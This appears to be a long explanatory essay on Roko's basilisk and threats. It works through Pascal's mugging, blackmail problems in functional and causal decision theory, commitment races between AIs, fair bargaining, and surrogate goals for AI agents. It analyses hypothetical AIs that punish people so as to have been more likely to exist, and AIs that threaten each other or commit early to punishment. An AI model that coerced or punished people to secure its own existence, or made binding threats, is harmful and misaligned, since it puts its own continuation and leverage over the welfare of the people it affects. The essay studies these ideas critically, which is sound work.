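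Ash's AI and Birch's AI both want to exist, so Ash's AI wants Alice to give her money to Ash and Birch's AI wants her to keep it. If she would otherwise never give, Ash's AI gains from a policy of punishing refusal as long as the policy makes her more than 2.4% likely to give. If she would otherwise certainly give, Birch's AI gains from a policy of punishing gifts to Ash as long as the policy makes her more than about 2% likely to keep her money.

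The competition may not be this even. If her gift lowered Birch's chance by only half a percentage point, Birch's AI would need her to be about 8.7% likely to hold back. Gladness therefore favours helping to the extent that a gift makes AI more likely overall, rather than shifting the chance between projects.

A defender may answer that AIs indifferent to human welfare would have a common interest in hurrying AI along, and might act as a bloc. They would still disagree about which of them should exist, and an AI with kinder goals might have had a better chance if people had taken longer. (See "When both sides can commit" on whether advanced agents would share such norms.)

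Alice may also be wrong about which AI her help will favour. For example, Ash might publish its research, and Birch might make better use of it. Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI that will punish her if her choice made it less likely to exist, and that she can tell with probability *r* which choice that is. Helping when she thinks the AI would want her to, instead of refusing, reduces her risk by (2*r* − 1) × 1%. With a million units at stake, this reduction is worth more than 20 units if *r* is above 50.1%. The dangers therefore cancel only if she has almost no idea which choice the AI would punish.

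### When nobody can judge the difference

Duncan's more modest version of the many-gods objection does not require the probabilities to be equal. He grants that scripture favors a Christian god, but considers it very weak evidence. But the wager is meant for people who lack sufficient evidence for God. A god who rewarded them for respecting that lack of evidence would be less unjust than one who rewarded them for ignoring it, and so, Duncan thinks, a little more plausible as a perfect being. Both gods are so improbable that the difference between their probabilities must be tiny, and he doubts that people can estimate probabilities precisely enough to say which god is more likely.

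Alice is in a similar position. Most agents would be glad if she helped, which counts in favour of helping, while competition between AIs and the possible punishment of those who give in count against it. Suppose she can say only that *a* − *b* − *g* lies between −0.001 and 0.001. With a million units at stake, helping could then be anything from 1,020 units worse than refusing to 980 units better.

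Duncan concludes that the wager is indeterminate, so a sceptic can rationally decline it. On this view, Alice can refuse without being irrational, but she has less reassurance than exact cancellation would give her. She may still be in danger, and the sum doesn't show that refusing is any safer.

The balance could tip towards refusing because giving in to one threat may encourage others. Birch's AI has a reason to threaten Alice only if threats can change what she does. If she gives in to Ash's AI out of fear, she shows that they can. This could give other agents a reason to threaten her too, including some that want the opposite of what Ash's AI wants, and she cannot satisfy them all.

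### Pascal's mugging

Since the required difference falls as the harm rises, a defender can answer any doubt about the probabilities by supposing a worse torture. Yudkowsky described this problem in 2007 and named it Pascal's mugging. In his version, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginably large number of people if he doesn't get it.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) replaces the threat with a promise. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet. It contains 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers to repay him tomorrow with extra days of happiness. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will keep any such promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days, or 99 after subtracting the one he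 gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

Defenders of the basilisk object to the comparison because we have much better reasons to expect a superintelligence than a wizard. This is fair, and Roko's estimate of 1 in 500 is far higher than 1 in 10 quadrillion. But Alice's decision depends on *a* − *b* − *g*, which could be tiny even if a superintelligence is certain to exist.

Hiller and Hasan adapt the many-gods objection to this case in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2023). They argue that Pascal can discount a tiny chance of a great reward if refusing is just as likely to bring many other rewards that nobody has drawn to his attention. In their dialogue, the mugger suggests that readers could imagine that the next person they speak to is secretly making them such an offer, and hand over their wallets. Alice is being asked to do something similar, since no AI has threatened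 her. Still, the reply works only if the neglected possibilities are symmetrical, so it cannot settle whether they are.

### Making the probability fall with the stakes

Another response is to believe the mugger less as he promises more. Baumann points out in *Counting on numbers* (2009) that Bostrom's Pascal already reasons like this about money. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will bring him 100 livres but a much lower chance that he will bring 20,000, and the mugger does not object.

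For Alice, the probability of a punishment would have to fall at least in proportion to its harm. If she sees a 1% chance of a punishment that would make her lose 100 units, her expected loss is 1 unit. A punishment 10,000 times as bad would then have a probability of at most 1 in a million, so her expected loss would still be at most 1 unit, far less than the 20 units she would lose by helping.

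It is hard to justify such a rule except as a way of avoiding the mugger's conclusion. Hiller and Hasan's Pascal tries the formula

$$P(x) = \frac{1}{10^6(x+1000)}$$

for the probability that the mugger will deliver *x* days of bliss. The expected reward is then always less than a millionth of a day. The mugger answers that for every promise of *x* days, his boss will supply 2<sup>*x*</sup> other muggers making the same promise. When Pascal adds up the possibilities, the total no longer converges, and he has to switch to a formula that falls much faster. The mugger complains that Pascal chose the new formula only to keep his wallet.

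Alice has a somewhat better reason to think extreme punishments are less likely. They may use more resources, and the more they frighten people, the less the AI needs to carry them out. But the probability may not fall as fast as the harm rises. An AI that enjoyed punishing people might be nearly as willing to punish them for a thousand years as for a hundred.

### Limiting how bad an outcome can be

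If utility is bounded, no outcome counts as worse than some fixed limit. At Roko's probability of 1 in 500, and with no rival punishers, a limit of 10,000 units would be just low enough to leave Alice no reason to pay, because her expected loss could not exceed 20 units. A limit of a million would not remove her reason to pay, because her expected loss could be as high as 2,000.

A low limit also affects decisions that don't involve muggers. Suppose that a thousand years of torture counts as 9,900 units out of a possible 10,000. A million years can then count as no more than 10,000, so Alice should prefer a 98% chance of a million years to a thousand years for certain. If the limit also applies to other people's suffering, she may care very little whether a disaster that has already harmed millions goes on to harm billions. Raising the limit makes these judgements more sensible but allows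 the mugger's threats to have more influence on her decisions.

### Penalising claims of great leverage

The economist Robin Hanson suggested being more sceptical of claims that one person can decide the fate of a vast number of others. If a single choice determines what happens to *N* people, only about one person in *N* can make such a choice. Dividing the claim's probability by *N* would cancel the advantage the mugger gets from adding victims.

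This would help Alice against stories with a million copies. It would help her less against a very long punishment of one person, unless she also treated each moment of that person's life as a separate victim.

The rule can also stop people from believing true things. Yudkowsky objected that it would require someone to reject a theory that gave her influence over enormous numbers of people, even on overwhelming evidence. Ordinary people may well have a little influence of this kind. The mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it, rather than on magic.

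### Ignoring tiny probabilities

Alice might decide to treat any probability below one in a million as zero. She would then give Bostrom's mugger nothing, whatever he promised.

If someone ignores very small probabilities, the threats she ignores will depend on how she divides up the possibilities. If she distinguishes 1,000 kinds of vengeful AI and gives each a probability of 1 in 2 million, she will ignore all of them, even though the chance that at least one exists could be as high as 1 in 2,000. Repeated risks raise the same problem. If a car journey had a 1 in 10 million chance of killing her, she would never wear a seat belt, even though 30,000 such journeys would carry a risk of death of about 0.3%.

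Someone who dismissed Roko's own estimate as too small to matter would have to ignore every probability up to 1 in 500. That would include the chance of her house burning down this year, so she would see no point in insuring against it.

### Allowing for mistakes

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to take into account that he may be wrong about his own expected utilities. This advice suits Alice's problem because nobody can measure *a* − *b*.

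Suppose her best estimate of the difference is 0.01, and such estimates are typically off by about 0.01. Beforehand, she expected the true difference to be within about 0.00001 of zero. The usual statistical correction combines her estimate with this earlier expectation, giving more weight to the less uncertain of the two. It shrinks her estimate about a millionfold, to 0.00000001. With a million units at stake, helping would save her an expected 0.01 units, so she keeps her money.

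But if the stakes were 10 billion units, helping would save her 100 units, so she would do it. The correction also assumes she had good reason to expect a difference close to zero, and the basilisk's defenders deny that she did.

All these remedies treat Alice's choice as a single calculation about how likely and how bad the punishment is. But Bostrom's mugger could come back the next evening with another promise, and tell his friends where Pascal lives. What someone loses by paying therefore depends partly on who else learns that she pays. (See "Refusing to give in as a policy".)

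## Refusing to give in as a policy

If Bostrom's mugger and his friends knew that Pascal never handed over his wallet, they would have no reason to visit him. Someone who makes a threat may have to carry it out at a loss, so making one is worthwhile only if the target might give in. In the inheritance case, Bob gains 20 units if Alice pays and loses 5 if he punishes her. If she would otherwise never pay, a policy of punishing her for refusing benefits him only if it makes her more than 20% likely to pay. Alice can therefore deter him without being certain to refuse. She would have to be much firmer if punishing her used up only 0.005 units, because Bob would then gain from the policy if she were more than 0.025% likely to pay.

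Alice's firmness protects her only if Bob's policy depends on it. Suppose he has to choose one policy for 100 people in Alice's position, and 30 of them would give in only if he was going to punish refusals. If he punishes everyone who refuses, he gains 600 units from those 30 and loses 350 on the other 70, a net gain of 250. If Alice is among the 70, he punishes her even though he gains nothing from punishing her. He would do better to exempt the 70 if he could identify them, but people who knew about the exemption would then have a reason to become refusers too (see "When both sides can commit"). If fewer than 20 of the 100 gave in, he would do better to spare everyone.

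### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares use a problem called mechanical blackmail to show how functional decision theory (FDT) leads an agent to refuse to pay. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim, and publishing it would cost each of them $1 million. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she cannot stop it herself. She doesn't want to be exposed, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she always predicts correctly. The program then notifies the victim by letter.

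A victim who follows causal decision theory (CDT) pays, because the program is already running and she will lose $1,000 if she pays or $1 million if she refuses. A victim who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also takes the letter as given, makes the same comparison and pays. The blackmailer can predict this, so she blackmails both. Either victim would have paid for a way to bind herself to refuse before the blackmailer made her prediction.

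An FDT agent chooses the output of her decision function, and the blackmailer's prediction depends on the same function. She therefore compares these two possibilities:

| What she does if a letter comes | Chance that a letter comes | Loss if it comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | 0% | $1 million | $0 |

She refuses, so the blackmailer leaves her alone.

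An FDT agent who has received the letter still considers a world in which it never came, because the blackmailer sent it on the basis of a prediction, and that prediction would have been different if her decision function gave a different answer. A perfect predictor never sends a letter to someone who would refuse it, so if she supposes that she refuses, she must also suppose that no letter came. A CDT agent keeps the letter fixed when she imagines refusing, which means imagining that an infallible blackmailer has made a mistake. The FDT agent uses the letter to identify which decision she is making, but she doesn't assume that it would have arrived whatever she decided.

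### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

Real blackmailers are fallible. Let *e* be the probability that someone who would refuse receives a threat anyway, *D* the amount demanded and *H* the harm threatened. If everyone who would pay receives a threat, refusing is the better policy when

$$eH < D \qquad\text{or}\qquad e < \frac{D}{H}$$

In mechanical blackmail, *D*/*H* is 0.1%. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, a policy of refusing loses $900 on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000. The FDT agent therefore refuses. She does so even if she is one of the unlucky 0.09% and knows that she is about to lose $1 million. At 0.11%, refusing would lose $1,100 on average, so she pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as an error rate at which she pays, which must be a slip.)

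The larger the demand is relative to the harm, the more often a threatener can mistakenly harm refusers before paying becomes the better policy. In Soares and Fallenstein's virus problem, paying $100 million prevents a $150 million loss, so refusing is the better policy unless the researcher would release the virus against more than two-thirds of refusers.

A blackmailer who threatens everyone, without predicting anything, has the same effect as one who makes mistakes. Suppose that 1 blackmailer in 500 does this, that the others predict perfectly, and that the victim cannot tell which kind has written to her. Then *e* is 0.2%, a policy of refusing loses $2,000 on average, and the FDT agent pays. If she could recognise the indiscriminate blackmailer, she would pay him and refuse the rest. A LessWrong user once proposed roughly this rule, which is to refuse only those blackmailers who can accurately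 model you, and saw that clever blackmailers would then pretend to be stupid. (See "When both sides can commit" on threateners who deliberately ignore whether their targets will refuse.)

This limits what refusal can do for Alice. A policy of refusing removes the motive of an AI that would punish her only because threats work on people like her, as in the threat Roko described. It has no effect on an AI that simply wants non-helpers to suffer. If she would lose 20 units by paying and a million by being punished, *D*/*H* is 1 in 50,000. FDT would then recommend that she pay if the chance of meeting the second kind of AI were above 1 in 50,000 and no rival AI was likely to punish her for helping.

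### A letter that only brings news

Another problem in the same paper looks like blackmail but works differently. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and works out what she would do if she received a letter asking for $1,000. He sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains all this. The problem is called XOR blackmail after "exclusive or", a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true, in this case that the house has termites and that she will pay.

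An EDT agent who receives the letter pays. Given the letter, paying means she has no termites and refusing means she does, and she would rather lose $1,000 than $1 million. She pays even if she is already nearly certain that she will. But paying does not affect whether she has termites, only the circumstances in which she receives a letter.

An earlier version of the problem by Soares and Fallenstein shows how expensive paying can be. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the sender of the letter asks for $100 million. An AI that would refuse loses $150 million 0.4% of the time, or $0.6 million on average. An AI that would pay loses the same amount to scandals, but it also receives the letter and pays $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal. It loses $100.2 million on average.

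CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. If the house does have termites, a CDT homeowner believes that had she paid, she would still have the termites and would have lost another $1,000. An FDT homeowner believes that had she paid, the letter would not have come, but the termites would still be there.

The predictor is not making a threat in the ordinary sense. He has no plan to harm anyone who refuses, and any damage happened before he wrote. But in mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer's program will cause the harm unless the victim pays.

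People can make the EDT agent's mistake about AI too. Suppose that generous societies tend to build safe AI, and someone donates to an AI project because donating would be a sign that she lives in a generous society. Her donation is evidence that her society will build safe AI, but it doesn't make her society any safer.

### Whether to refuse once the threat has come

Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT's advice to refuse blackmail is insane. Suppose a blackmailer can ruin you by revealing something you did, and a single payment of $1 will keep him quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, but not perfect. You are certain that nothing like this will happen to you again, so refusing would not discourage other blackmailers. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. "You are being blackmailed. Not being blackmailed isn't on the table," he writes,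 so he considers it irrelevant that refusers seldom receive such demands.

One commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the case is impossible with a perfect predictor, because an FDT agent would never be in it. Schwarz answered that he meant a fallible predictor. Another commenter pointed out that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If avoiding ruin is worth $100,000 to you, the condition above implies that you should refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer threatens fewer than 1 in 100,000 refusers. This makes the example more extreme than it first appears, but as Schwarz replied, a blackmailer could be that reliable, and FDT would then still recommend accepting ruin to save a dollar.

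The LessWrong user dxu argued that you cannot assume you are the real victim. The person considering the letter might be a hypothetical version of you, whose answer determines whether the real you ever receives one. Schwarz rejected this because he was sure that he was real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. If the blackmailer predicts people by running conscious simulations of them, dxu has a point, and even a CDT agent might refuse in case she was the simulation. But if the blackmailer relies on a shrewd reading of her character, the prediction gives her no reason to doubt that she is real.

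Schwarz's deeper complaint is that FDT confuses a good disposition with a good act. Among agents who have already received the letter, those who pay do far better. But agents who refuse may do better over their whole lives, once we also count how often they receive such letters. Schwarz accepts that lifetime results matter to an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build, but they don't show that the agent acts rationally each time it does what the engineer intended. Lewis and Parfit drew the same distinction about retaliation.

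Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an FDT agent holding the letter would not want to switch to CDT, because according to her own theory, agents who switch receive more letters. They also claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every "fair" problem they know of, meaning one whose outcome depends on what the agent does in it and not on which theory she follows. Schwarz suspects they tailored this standard to suit FDT. A defender of CDT could say that Newcomb's problem is unfair too, since the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box.

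Another of Schwarz's examples is closer to the basilisk. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore seems to recommend that he have children, even though he already exists and having them can only make his life worse. One commenter objected that the father's choice cannot have been the same, because the father's own existence was not at stake in the same way. Schwarz replied that the man needs only some reason to think it was the same, and that nobody had shown in detail what FDT would recommend instead. An AI would be reasoning like this man if it used resources to punish people so that it would have been more likely to exist.

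Schwarz also thinks that people can resist blackmail without a new decision theory. A CDT agent with enough pride refuses because she hates to submit. In mechanical blackmail, refusing to submit would have to be worth more than $999,000 to her. In the inheritance case, it would have to be worth more than 80 units to Alice, the difference between her losses from punishment and from paying. If the blackmailer can see that she is this proud, he leaves her alone. A defender of FDT objected in the comments that this blurs the difference between an agent's goals and her strategy for achieving them. That difference matters to someone designing an ideal agent, but a person who just wants to be left alone can use either method if it works.

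### Commitment and choice

Both sides agree that it would be good to bind yourself to refuse before the blackmailer makes his prediction. Some people sympathetic to FDT have concluded that it is a theory about which choices to bind yourself to, and that CDT or EDT may still be right about which choices are rational in the moment. On this view, you should resolve now, once and for all, to do whatever you would have wanted to commit yourself to. You then refuse the blackmailer because of that resolution, and can admit that you would be better off paying.

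The philosopher Will MacAskill devised a case that shows what such a resolution could require. You must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box involves a minor inconvenience. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in the left-hand box if he expected you to take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. He was wrong only once in a trillion trillion times. You can see that the left-hand box contains a bomb. Before he made his prediction, you would have wanted to commit yourself to taking that box, since this would almost certainly have spared you the inconvenience at a negligible risk of death. FDT therefore tells you to take it even though the bomb will kill you. Critics think this refutes FDT, while on the commitment view you made a sensible resolution and had terrible luck.

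The two views differ about what a person must do in advance. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an FDT agent needs no earlier promise. But if FDT is only a theory of commitment, the person must have changed in some way before the prediction. Saying "I will refuse" is not enough if she would break down and pay when the letter came. A good predictor would foresee this and write to her anyway, because his choice depends on whether she would actually refuse, even if refusing would be rational.

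### Threats and offers

Someone who refused every demand backed by a consequence could never buy bread, because a baker withholds bread from anyone who doesn't pay. The policy therefore has to be to refuse threats and accept trades, which are harder to tell apart than they seem.

Kiener's *Coercion* explains that a threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, while an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Applying this distinction requires a baseline to compare the outcome with. In 1969, the philosopher Robert Nozick suggested two: what would normally happen and what morality requires. They agree about a robber who demands your money or your life. They disagree about a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and now proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does him some service. This is an offer compared with a normal morning, but a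 threat compared with what morality requires of the owner, which includes not owning a slave. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, so the slave receives a threat. Critics have asked why the recipient's preference should settle the matter.

*Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, describes another difficulty, raised by Harry Frankfurt. A merchant who raises his prices makes his customers worse off than they normally are, yet he has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt proposed a "subtraction baseline", which takes away what the proposer contributes. The merchant is still making an offer, because without him there would be no goods, while the slave owner is making a threat, because without him there would be no beating.

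This baseline also has awkward cases. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Jones disapproves of his neighbour Smith watching television, and Smith proposes to stop for a fee. Without Smith, there would be no television watching for Jones to disapprove of, so the proposal counts as a threat under the subtraction baseline. Yet most people would say that Smith may watch what he likes and charge for stopping.

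LessWrong users tried to define blackmail by comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the other person had never communicated with you. This test works for letters and phone calls but not for retroactive punishment, because the AI never communicates with Alice. If it punishes her in 2060, the outcome is the same as it would have been without communication, so by this test it has not threatened her.

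For someone deciding whether to refuse, a more useful baseline is what the other party would do if they knew she would refuse. Bob would not punish Alice if he knew she would refuse, so his plan to punish her is a threat. The table compares this baseline with the others.

| Proposal | Normal events | Morality | Subtraction | Treatment of a known refuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A robber demands money | Threat | Threat | Threat | Threat, if he would not bother to rob her |
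| The slave owner proposes to skip a beating | Offer | Threat | Threat | Offer, if he would beat the slave anyway |
| The merchant raises his prices | Threat | Offer | Offer | Offer, if he would sooner keep the goods |
| Smith proposes to watch less television | Offer | Offer | Threat | Offer, if he watches because he enjoys it |
| A kind AI denies non-helpers the plenty it would otherwise give everyone | Threat | Threat, if it owes them plenty | Offer | Threat |

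Most accounts of coercion since Nozick's have concentrated on how the target's situation changes, according to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*. The baseline in the last column, what would have happened if the target were known to refuse, depends on the other party's reasons. If Smith took up television only so that Jones would pay him to stop, Jones would have had a quiet evening if he were known never to pay. The slave owner's proposal is monstrous, but if he beats his slave out of habit, the slave gains nothing by being known to refuse it. This baseline is therefore a poor guide to who is behaving wrongly. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful, depending on the question, and the question here is only whether a policy of refusing would have prevented the proposal.

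One LessWrong user suspected that any such definition would be empty. If a "threat" is just a proposal that you benefit from being known to refuse, then "refuse threats" only means "do what benefits you". This objection is largely right. A customer known never to accept a price rise may get the old price, so the definition also covers price rises, though nobody would call haggling resisting blackmail. The rule saves effort in clear cases, but in unclear ones Alice has to work out what the other party would have done if they had expected her to refuse.

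### What refusing means for a person today

In mechanical blackmail, the victim has received a letter and a program is counting down. A person reading about the basilisk has received no demand, so refusing to give in only requires her not to let the story change what she does.

Ignoring the threat is enough to refuse it. Someone who never thinks about it is as likely to help an AI that would punish her as one that would spare her, so an AI would gain nothing by punishing her. The same is true of someone who thinks about it and carries on as before. She can still work on AI or give money to it if she was going to do so for other reasons, because the threat hasn't changed her decision. If she dropped those plans out of defiance, her choice would still depend on the threat.

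She does not need to make a vow first. In ordinary blackmail, a vow has to come before the blackmailer predicts how the victim will respond, so a victim who thinks of it after opening the letter is too late. No AI that could punish her has yet predicted what she will do. If one ever studies her, it will have the record of what she did throughout her life, which is better evidence than a promise. A vow might still help someone who expects to lose her nerve, as telling friends helps people give up smoking, but the AI gains just as little if she refuses without one.

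Many anxious readers worry most about having already thought about the argument, since Roko's AI would punish only people who had. Reading the argument does make it possible for a person to give in. But she is a worthwhile target only if she would actually do so, and only for an AI that was really going to punish her. Understanding how such a threat could work on an ideal agent does not make her respond as that agent would, just as understanding a confidence trick does not make someone fall for it.

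Someone who has already given money out of fear is in much the same position. She would have been just as afraid of an AI that was going to spare her, so she can stop giving whenever she likes.

LessWrong's moderators hear about once a month from a new user who is frightened of the basilisk or something like it. These users often get a careful explanation and come back with an exception it didn't cover. Someone with a policy of refusing doesn't need an answer to every exception. If a new variant of the argument would frighten Alice just as much whether or not any AI meant to act on it, she can leave it unanswered.

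## When both sides can commit

Alice gains by being known to refuse threats, because Bob then has no reason to threaten her. But Bob also gains by being known to punish refusal, because Alice then has a reason to give in. If Alice can commit to refusing whatever Bob does, Bob can likewise commit to punishing her refusal, even when he knows she won't give in.

In 1984, Parfit imagined two people on a desert island. One of them always carries out his threats, and he makes the other man his slave by threatening to blow up the island with a bomb. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats, and his master can see the change. Parfit notes that the master had foolishly not threatened to ignore such a change. Later the master forgets that the other man has changed and threatens him over a coconut. The man ignores the threat, so the master blows them both up.

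### Two equilibria

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose a policy without seeing the other's. With the payoffs from the inheritance case, there are four possible results:

| | Alice pays if Bob would punish her | Alice always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bob punishes refusals | Alice −20, Bob +20 | Alice −100, Bob −5 |
| Bob never punishes | Alice 0, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 0 |

Like the game where they submitted programs, this one has two equilibria: either Bob punishes refusals and Alice pays, or Alice always refuses and Bob never punishes. Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection problem" for the question of which one the players will reach.

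The usual example is the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) uses a version in which a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the other gets 1. Each gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if they crash. Either driver can be the one who goes straight in equilibrium, and if each expects to be that driver, they crash.

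Sharing a decision theory doesn't determine which side gives in. Two exact copies that followed functional decision theory would both swerve, because they could only make the same choice, and each gets 3 if both swerve and −9 if neither does. But Alice and Bob are not copies, and they face different choices. One LessWrong user imagines an agent with a cookie and another with a letter threatening to destroy the universe unless he gets it. If the first agent resolves never to give up the cookie, she is in effect threatening him too, because sending the letter would then destroy them both. Any argument for refusing no matter what the other agent does also seems to support sending the letter no matter what. Another user replied that timeless decision theory gives no definite answer here, since each agent's best policy depends on the other's.

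Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this difficulty in mechanical blackmail, because their blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay. But a blackmailer who exempts known refusers gives his other targets a reason to refuse too. If Bob exempted the 70 refusers among his 100 targets, and 18 of the other 30 then refused too, he would gain 240 units from the 12 who still paid, less than the 250 he gets by punishing everyone who refuses.

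The targets could pressure Bob in return if so many of them refused to pay that his policy became unprofitable. But each would be tempted to pay, because she would then lose 20 units instead of 100.

### Racing to commit

A driver can win a game of chicken by throwing her steering wheel out of the window, provided the other driver sees her do it and can still swerve. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AIs might race each other to make similar commitments. He is concerned with agents that consider only the consequences of their options, not how they came to have those options. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who is likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. Each agent therefore wants to commit first, so that the other has to adapt.

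Kokotajlo uses "before" to refer to how much an agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. An agent that doesn't know about a threat can't be influenced by it, so it may be better off not finding out about threats.

Suppose Alice thinks there is a probability *q* that Bob has already committed to punishing her if she refuses. If she commits to refusing without finding out, she loses 100*q* on average. If she studies him first, and he sees her hesitating and commits, she loses 20 whether or not he had already committed. Committing blindly is therefore better for her if *q* is below 20%. Suppose Bob thinks there is a probability *r* that Alice has already committed to refusing. Committing blindly gains him 20(1 − *r*) − 5*r* on average. If waiting would let her commit first and leave him with nothing, he should commit blindly when *r* is below 80%. If each thinks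 the other is probably still undecided, both may commit, in which case Alice loses 100 and Bob loses 5.

Thinking for longer would help AIs make more sensible commitments, but it might also reveal something that made them give in. Kokotajlo worries that this could push AIs to commit while they are still immature. In his example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullying severely but have different ideas of what counts as bullying, and they go to war when they meet many years later.

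Two AIs could each follow a respectable standard of fairness and still disagree about how to split something. Suppose they are dividing 10 units of energy and the second AI can use at most 5. The Nash bargaining solution is the split with the largest product of the two gains, which is 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could have got, so the first receives 6⅔ and the second 3⅓. An AI that follows one standard could regard an AI that follows the other as a bully.

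Kokotajlo considers the objection that brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI could bind itself simply by changing its code, and might be harder to retaliate against. He admits that he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad he could not commit himself to anything.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, first argued that a superintelligence could resist this kind of influence by committing before it simulated the other side. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The post now claims only that its solution would stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from leading to disaster.

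A person deciding today whether to help a future AI moves first in Kokotajlo's sense, even if she has never heard of commitment races. She cannot see what the AI will commit to, but the AI may have a record of what she did.

### Accepting an unfair split some of the time

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly when someone else seems to have committed first. He illustrates a better response with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the second player rejects the proposal. The second player could reject every offer below $5, but then she would get nothing from anyone who offered $4.

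His rule is to accept an unfair split only with a probability that removes the gain from proposing it. If the other player demands *d* and his fair share is *f*, she accepts with a probability *p* such that

$$pd < f$$

For a demand of $6 when $5 is fair, *p* should be slightly less than 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5, so he would have done better to propose an equal split. These are the limits for several demands:

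| Demand | Her share if she accepts | *p* must be below | Her expected amount at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4 | 83.3% | $3.33 |
| $8 | $2 | 62.5% | $1.25 |
| $9 | $1 | 55.6% | $0.56 |

Mikhail Samin's *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* extends this rule to the game of chicken, with a crash worth −100 and a fair outcome worth 2. A driver who always goes straight gets 5 if the other driver swerves. If the other driver swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100, or 1.85, which is less than the fair outcome. The other driver therefore doesn't have to crash every time to make the commitment unprofitable.

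Probabilistic rejection helps Alice much less, because Bob's fair share is nothing and she has to keep her chance of paying just under 20%. If he threatens her anyway, she loses about 84 units on average, compared with 100 if she always refuses and 20 if she always pays.

The rule also depends on what each side considers fair. In the energy example, the first AI may sincerely ask for 6⅔ units while the second thinks 5 is fair. The second then accepts just under 75% of the time, and otherwise neither gets anything. If failing to agree meant war, an unfair demand would hurt the first AI more, so the second could accept more often, but some chance of war would remain.

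A critic on LessWrong points out that the demander can find out what the other agent considers fair and make a rule of punishing her more the further her standard is from his. This gives her a reason to adopt his standard. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents not to reward such attempts to outsmart them. The critic accepts that a superintelligence could refuse to reward them, but asks why most superintelligences would.

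Repeated offers cause another problem. If Alice considers each offer separately, a proposer can start with a very unfair one and improve it slightly each time she refuses. If she refuses to consider further unfair offers, he can demand $9 first, then propose an equal split if she rejects that. One commenter on Samin's post calculates that the proposer gets $7 on average if she accepts the first offer half the time. Samin suggests rejecting the first offer from anyone who behaves like this and explaining the policy to them. Another commenter worries that this would rule out honest second offers from people who had learned something new.

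A threatener might also try to look like someone who isn't responding to the target at all. Any sensible person gets out of the way of a rolling boulder, so agents may want to resemble boulders or send someone with no authority to negotiate. Samin answers that the target should swerve for natural boulders but not for ones that somebody made to influence her. This requires her to tell the two apart.

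Nobody has derived this behaviour from a formal decision theory. Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, says he doesn't know how to generalise Yudkowsky's reasoning. The best solution may be for everyone to try to win the races as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky agrees there is a structural problem he cannot resolve, and says he was only describing properties that a solution should have.

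### Making a carried-out threat harmless

Another approach is to reduce the harm when the two sides fail to agree. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, while working there. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" in a 2017 blog post.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that makes decisions for a business owner. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the business unless it leaves the market. The owner can make the agent care as much about preventing the rival from burning $100 as about preventing the advertisements. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead, which costs the same and is just as likely to work. If the agent refuses and the rival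 carries out this threat, the owner loses nothing.

Suppose Alice had such an agent and it gave in to Bob 60% of the time. Bob would gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 5, or 10 units on average, whichever kind of threat he made. Alice would lose 52 units on average if he threatened her directly, but only 12 if he threatened the surrogate goal. Bob would have no reason to object, because his threats would work as well as before.

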